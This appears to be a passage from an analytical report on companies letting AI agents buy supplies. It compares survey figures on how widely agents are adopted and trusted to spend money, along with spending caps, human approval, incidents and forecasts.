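The $5,000 cap per order would probably not have blocked any of these purchases, since most cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The total budgets limited the losses, because bad orders could take no more than $1,000 from the agent's account at the newsroom shop and $21,000 at the café. A company that gives an agent a small separate account gets the same protection.

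These cases don't show how often a per-order cap prevents a large loss. The agents had small budgets, and in Project Vend a person checked each purchase, so a misplaced zero had little chance of causing one. The manufacturer buys steel by the ton, so it should keep its cap.

The manufacturer should also use feedback from the people who receive the goods. In Stockholm, the baristas found errors that no financial check would have caught, but the agent kept ordering despite a shelf of unwanted supplies. Warehouse staff could mark a delivery as unneeded when they record its receipt, and the policy service could then escalate further orders for that item until someone has looked into it.

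## How far delegation has spread in supply chains and procurement

Nobody appears to have counted the companies that, like the manufacturer, let an AI agent buy within a limit. Most surveys ask about something broader, such as whether a company uses AI or has tried an agent, and the reported shares range from 9% to nearly 90%. There are four stages on the way to software that spends a company's money, and surveys often fail to distinguish them.

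| Stage | What it would look like at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Using AI | A buyer asks a chatbot to summarise a supplier's contract |
| Piloting agents | An agent compares quotes in a trial, and a buyer places the orders |
| Letting agents act | An agent moves bearings between two warehouses without asking |
| Letting agents commit money | An agent sends a supplier a $4,800 order that nobody has approved |

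### Companies that use AI

Government statistics are most useful for the first stage. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was about 37% (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*). AI use is below the national average among wholesale distributors, which sell manufacturers many of their spare parts (Distribution Strategy Group, *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate*, 2026).

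*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Firms using AI were therefore larger than average, so a company wondering what its competitors do will learn most from the figure for firms of its own size.

Official figures on agents are scarce. Contractors surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 for *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a report by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. Technopolis Group, one of the contractors, says 16% used at least one AI technology. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts the share of those users with agents at only 7%, which works out at about 1% of all UK businesses. The survey is 18 months old, and most of the businesses in it were small, so it is weak evidence about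 large manufacturers today.

### Companies that have tried agents

The consultancy Capgemini found that 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents in their supply chains in 2026, up from 16% a year earlier, according to the logistics magazine MHL News. Capgemini Research Institute's *New-generation supply chain* (2025) splits the 16% into 7% that were piloting agents, 5% that were already using them, and 4% that had implemented systems of several agents. If those proportions stayed the same, about 12% of organisations had working agents in 2026.

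A survey from almost the same months of 2025 produced a far higher figure. Economist Impact questioned over 400 executives in the US and Europe for GEP, which sells procurement software. GEP's *How Far Will AI Agents Go?* reports that 40% of firms were using agents in "cross-functional roles" and another third were piloting them, a total of about 73%, compared with Capgemini's 16%. Both surveys questioned supply-chain executives, and a gap of 57 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone with samples of this size. The executives must have had different things in mind, or worked at very different companies.

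Other surveys suggest that supply-chain projects seldom get past the early stages. HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over*, written with the outsourcing company Genpact, reports that 13% of supply-chain organisations have completed an AI deployment in at least one area. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were redesigning their processes around AI straight away. The rest were adding AI to particular tasks or scaling it up gradually.

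Procurement may be further along, at least when companies buy technology. BCG, a consultancy, surveyed more than 200 heads of IT, procurement leaders and technology buyers. Most of their companies were piloting or deploying agents, according to IADS's *Scaling agentic AI in procurement is an organisational challenge* (2026). The benefits so far are mostly internal, such as faster processing and less manual work, and companies have been slower to get better deals from suppliers. In the survey, 71% of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier.

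### Agents that act without approval

Between April and June 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 48% said agents can start and complete tasks that span several workflows. Those agents may still need a person's approval partway through, so the figure does not show how many companies have granted execution rights. Only 61% said their organisations had clear rules about who decides what and applied them consistently.

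Nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers surveyed by the software company SAS said that agents play some decision-making role in their organisations, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). This question was even broader, because an agent that only recommends the cheapest quote could count.

MIT's logistics centre and Mecalux, which sells warehouse equipment and software, asked nearly 2,000 supply-chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries what their agents may decide without human approval. Agents could move inventory in 51% of the uses described and correct data in 42%, according to MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*. They could make commitments to customers in only 22% and financial decisions in 12%. The reversibility test would produce roughly the same order. Bearings sent to the wrong warehouse,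 for example, can usually be sent back.

The percentages are shares of agent uses, not of companies. If every company used agents for eight tasks and let them make financial decisions in one, agents would be making financial decisions in 12.5% of uses but at 100% of companies. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many uses each company has.

### Agents that commit money

The most direct figures on money come from a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders that the consultancy EY conducted with Oxford Economics in July and August 2026. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41% of the organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

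EY's 21% is a share of organisations that already used agents and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million, so the share of all companies must be a good deal lower. An organisation also counts if its agents only initiate transactions, as the manufacturer's agent does when it proposes the $7,200 steel order for a manager to approve. The figure covers every department, so a bank whose agent moves money between accounts would count even if it bought nothing.

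Multiplying the EY and Capgemini figures gives a rough idea of how common purchasing agents might be. If 22% of large companies have agents in their supply chains, including pilots, and 21% of those let agents initiate transactions, then just under 5% of large companies have purchasing agents. Excluding pilots brings the figure to about 3%. This assumes that companies with supply-chain agents are as willing to let them handle money as companies that use agents in general. The warehouse survey suggests they may be less willing. But some companies may run purchasing agents in the finance department and not count them as supply-chain agents, which would raise the figure.

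In EY's survey, about a third of leaders trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval. Fewer let agents do so. Some leaders who trust agents but don't let them act may work in organisations that have no agent able to do the job.

Other surveys find much less trust. The planning-software company RELEX surveyed 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing and wholesale in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Advancing Into Core Supply Chain Decisions* (Onat) reports that only 10% trusted AI to make supply-chain decisions completely independently, while 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide. SAS, by contrast, found that 66% trusted agentic AI. These answers may not conflict if the surveys didn't specify an amount, because a manager could trust an agent with a $200 order for gloves and still want to approve a $20,000 machine part.

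### Incidents and near misses

Ninety-nine percent of the organisations in EY's survey had an agent issue or near miss in the previous 12 months that required somebody to step in or repair something. However, EY did not measure severity, and it counted incorrect actions that a control had blocked before they did any harm. If the manufacturer's policy service stopped a $12,000 order for 400 bearings, that could count, even though the limit had worked. A company with hundreds of agent actions a day and no near misses in a year might have reason to worry that nobody was checking for them.

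EY uses the term "agentic chain of control" for monitoring, detection and recovery that cover most or all of an organisation's agents. Among organisations whose agents had taken an incorrect action, 77% of those with such a chain stopped every incorrect action before it took effect, compared with 62% of those without one. Only 6% of the organisations, about 105, had such a chain, and EY warns that the difference may have other causes. EY did not check whether the controls worked, and an organisation with poor monitoring may not know about all its errors.

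Many companies cannot shut an agent down quickly. EY found that 65% could immediately stop an agent or withdraw its access, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. This affects a company's maximum exposure in purchasing, because an agent that nobody can stop keeps spending until it reaches a cap.

### The main surveys compared

Sponsors rarely include their full questions in their press summaries, so the table follows the sponsors' wording as closely as possible.

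| Survey and what its sponsor sells | Date | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY (advice) | July–August 2026 | 1,754 leaders of large organisations that use agents | Agents make or approve material decisions; initiate financial transactions; sign and execute contracts | 41%; 21%; 19% |
| MIT and Mecalux (warehouse systems) | 2026 | Nearly 2,000 warehouse and supply-chain professionals | Agent uses that need no human approval for inventory movements; for financial decisions | 51%; 12% |
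| Capgemini (advice and IT services) | 2026 | 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries | Has piloted or implemented supply-chain agents | 22% |
| Gartner (research and advice) | November 2025 | 140 senior supply-chain leaders | Is pursuing immediate transformational redesign with AI | 17% |
| IBM (software and advice) | April–June 2026 | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | Agents can start and complete tasks across workflows | 48% |
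| RELEX (planning software) | January 2026 | 514 retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply-chain leaders | Trusts AI to decide completely independently | 10% |
| BCG (advice) | 2026 | More than 200 heads of IT, procurement leaders and technology buyers | Names trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier | 71% |
| Economist Impact for GEP (procurement software) | January–March 2025 | Over 400 executives in the US and Europe | Uses agents in cross-functional roles | 40% |

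Only the EY and warehouse surveys come close to measuring who may spend money. Neither included a question about spending limits, so neither shows whether a typical cap is $500 or $50,000.

### Why the figures differ so much

AI surveys have disagreed before. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review by Crane, Green and Soto of 16 surveys on AI use at work. Their estimates for mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Those surveys covered only the first of the four stages, and questions about agents leave more room for interpretation.

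EY's results cover only organisations that use agents, so they cannot show how many organisations do. The warehouse survey has a milder form of the same problem. MIT and Mecalux (2025) sought organisations with meaningful levels of warehouse activity and technology adoption. That sample is useful for studying how companies use the technology, but it inflates any estimate of how many use it. In the 2026 survey, 56% of organisations reported agents in large-scale deployment or full integration, more than twice the share in Capgemini's survey that had even piloted them.

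Adoption also varies by country and industry. In a PwC survey of more than 150 executives in India, 36% had no immediate plans to adopt generative AI, according to Express Computer's *Why most enterprise AI supply chain bets still aren't paying off*. Among carmakers, Capgemini found that 68% had launched at least one agent pilot, as LeMagIT's *IA agentique dans l'automobile* (2026) reports. That is three times Capgemini's supply-chain figure for the same year, but it counts pilots in any department, such as customer service, so it may include carmakers with no agents in purchasing.

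Capgemini's 2025 report defines agentic AI as systems that can operate and make decisions without constant human oversight. It quotes a supply-chain director who uses agents to read order data from PDFs and emails and enter it in other systems. Software has done versions of this work for years, and many such programs would not be agents by the definition used here, which requires a loop of planning, acting and observing. Under a looser definition, an executive could even count a stock program that reorders 500 bolts whenever a bin runs low.

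In the same report, only 9% of organisations had implemented agents, but a chart of individual uses, such as checking suppliers and tracking disruptions, shows "full-scale adoption" of between 35% and 42%. Both figures come from the same 1,000 executives. The gap may come from loose definitions, as perhaps some executives counted ordinary analytics software when asked about particular tasks.

The executives who answer such surveys may not know what their staff have installed. In an EY poll of 500 US technology leaders in February 2026, respondents estimated that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight (*autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind*, 2026). Those projects could include purchasing agents. Executives may also be too optimistic about projects they paid for. In the warehouse survey, respondents said that 81% of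 agent uses had brought at least a moderate improvement, but only 36% had brought significant gains that were measured and documented.

Usage logs avoid this problem because they record what software did. Anthropic found that back-office automation made up 9.1% of the tool calls agents made with its models, second to software engineering, according to SME Pilot's *AI agents are coming to back-office operations* (2026). A tool call is a single action through another program, such as opening a file or searching a database. The figure covers only one company's models, and because it counts actions, an agent that reads a thousand invoices adds far more to it than one that places a single $5,000 order. Purchasing-software vendors and card companies could count orders that no person approved, but none appears to have published such a count.

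Nearly all the survey sponsors sell software or advice, and they can profit from both high and low adoption figures. High figures may make companies without agents fear falling behind, while low figures suggest that companies need help. Genpact has published both kinds. In its survey of 2,005 executives, 79% reported agents in production (Mills, 2026, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*), but only 20% used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, 2026, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*). Both figures could be correct, but a headline writer can choose to report only one.

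Figures also lose their meaning as people repeat them. At least four results from these surveys are 83%. In EY's survey, 83% of agent-using organisations give agents low-risk internal tasks such as summarising documents. In the HFS survey, 83% of supply-chain organisations are investing in AI of any kind. Gartner found that 83% of supply-chain leaders were adopting AI gradually, and a separate Gartner survey found that 83% of organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating their planning, according to MHL News. A claim that "83% of supply chains have adopted AI" could be a garbled version of any of these.

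A company that wants to compare itself with others could ask a narrower question, such as "In the past month, did an AI agent place an order or pay an invoice that no person had approved, and what was the largest amount?" Someone could check the answer against purchasing records, and it would depend little on what the respondent meant by trust.

### How fast delegation is growing

Estimating how fast agent adoption is spreading requires asking similar people the same question at least twice, and few surveys have done this. In April 2025, for example, EY found that 34% of 500 senior leaders had begun trying agents and 14% had fully implemented them, according to Tech Brew's *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds* (2025). EY's later survey included only agent users, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast adoption grew.

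The best pair of surveys for comparison comes from Capgemini. The share of companies that had piloted or implemented supply-chain agents rose from 16% to 22%, an increase of six percentage points. The samples were not random, but if they had been random samples of 1,000 each, the margin of error on that change would be about three and a half points, so the increase is probably more than chance. At six points a year, half of such companies would reach at least the pilot stage in about 2031, although two surveys are too few to show whether growth is speeding up.

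In the earlier survey, 17% of companies said they would start using agents within a year. If they all had, the share using agents would have reached at least 33%. The 2025 survey found 22%, which suggests that about a third followed through, assuming the two groups of companies were similar and the surveys were roughly a year apart. Supply-chain managers might apply that discount to the plans counted in other surveys that add together companies "using or planning to use" AI.

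The share of executives in Capgemini's surveys who expect fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%, a larger change than the rise in adoption. Support for human control barely changed. In 2025, 85% thought people must validate agents' decisions, and in 2026, 84% said people must keep the authority to do so.

Capgemini did not follow the same executives from one year to the next, so its results cannot show who changed their mind or why, including whether companies learned from their agents' mistakes. Rising adoption is compatible with falling expectations. A company can raise an agent's cap from $5,000 to $10,000 next year without planning to close its purchasing department. The 25% refers to full automation, so it is not comparable with another figure from the 2025 report, where 66% expected agents to take most supply-chain decisions within three to five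 years.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), from the news site VentureBeat, reports a sharper fall, from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. These figures concern changes to live software, not purchasing. They give the share of organisations with autonomous agents that either let certain changes go out based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, 32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it.

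The two samples are only partly comparable because they consisted of different VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44%), but this does not explain the fall, because the figure among these buyers also dropped, from 88% to 61%. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organisations with agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Plumb describes the rise in plans to keep human review, from 20% to 42%, as statistically significant. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the rise could still reflect a difference in who volunteered. Companies rarely rebuild their release systems in a month, so any real change was probably mostly in their plans.

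Official surveys repeat their questions more carefully, though they ask mainly about AI in general. In the UK, the share of businesses with ten or more employees using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported by the law firm CMS. The average number of AI technologies per adopting business grew much more slowly, from 1.4 to 1.6, and only 10% of adopters used AI extensively. In the US, the Census Bureau broadened its AI questions in November 2025, so a rise between summer 2025 and spring 2026 could partly reflect the new wording.

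### What the forecasts count

Gartner's best-known supply chain prediction, announced in March 2026, is that AI will resolve 60% of disruptions without human intervention by 2031 (Gartner, 2026). Gartner did not give the current share, so we cannot calculate how fast it would have to grow.

Gartner's forecast counts disruptions, and most disruptions are small. Suppose the manufacturer has 100 in a year. Sixty are late deliveries that cost $200 each, which an agent handles by ordering from another approved supplier. The other 40 cost $20,000 each and need people. The agent has resolved 60% of the disruptions, but they account for only about 1.5% of the total cost. It may also have resolved some of them without spending anything, for example by changing a delivery date. The forecast could therefore come true while people still made nearly every expensive decision.

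In the same announcement, Gartner recommends limiting full automation to low-risk decisions for now, because of immature technology and poor data, and using AI to support human judgment where the stakes are higher. The consultancy Deloitte quotes several other Gartner forecasts in its reports on supply chains.

| Gartner forecast | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of supply-chain disruptions by 2031 | Disruptions resolved without people | How large they are, and whether the agent spends money |
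| 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028 | Decisions that software makes by itself | How much each decision matters |
| A third of business software applications by 2028 | Products that include agentic AI | Whether customers switch it on |
| 40% of business software applications by the end of 2026 | Products that include agents | The same |
| 50% of cross-functional supply-chain software by 2030 | Products that include agents | The same, and what limits customers set |

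Of the Gartner forecasts Deloitte quotes, the closest to a forecast of delegation is that AI agents will make 15% of daily decisions, though that covers all kinds of work. The software forecasts are about what vendors will ship, and a company can own purchasing software with an agent in it and leave the agent's spending cap at zero. Deloitte quotes a forecast that 40% of applications will include agents by the end of 2026 in one report, and a third by 2028 in another. These are consistent only if Gartner revised its forecast or used a narrower definition for the later date.

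Warehouse professionals are also optimistic. In the survey by MIT and Mecalux, 57% of companies expected AI to make or execute more than a quarter of their operational decisions autonomously by 2028. Among companies that had fully integrated the technology, 70% did. Experience with AI may have made these companies confident, or the most confident companies may have integrated it first. Most operational decisions in a warehouse are about where to put things, so AI could handle a quarter of them without ordering anything from a supplier.

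Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI, at least over a few months. In the third quarter of 2023, US businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. By the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. These businesses were predicting their own adoption of the first of the four stages six months ahead, while Gartner is predicting other companies' adoption of the third stage, and perhaps the fourth, five years ahead.
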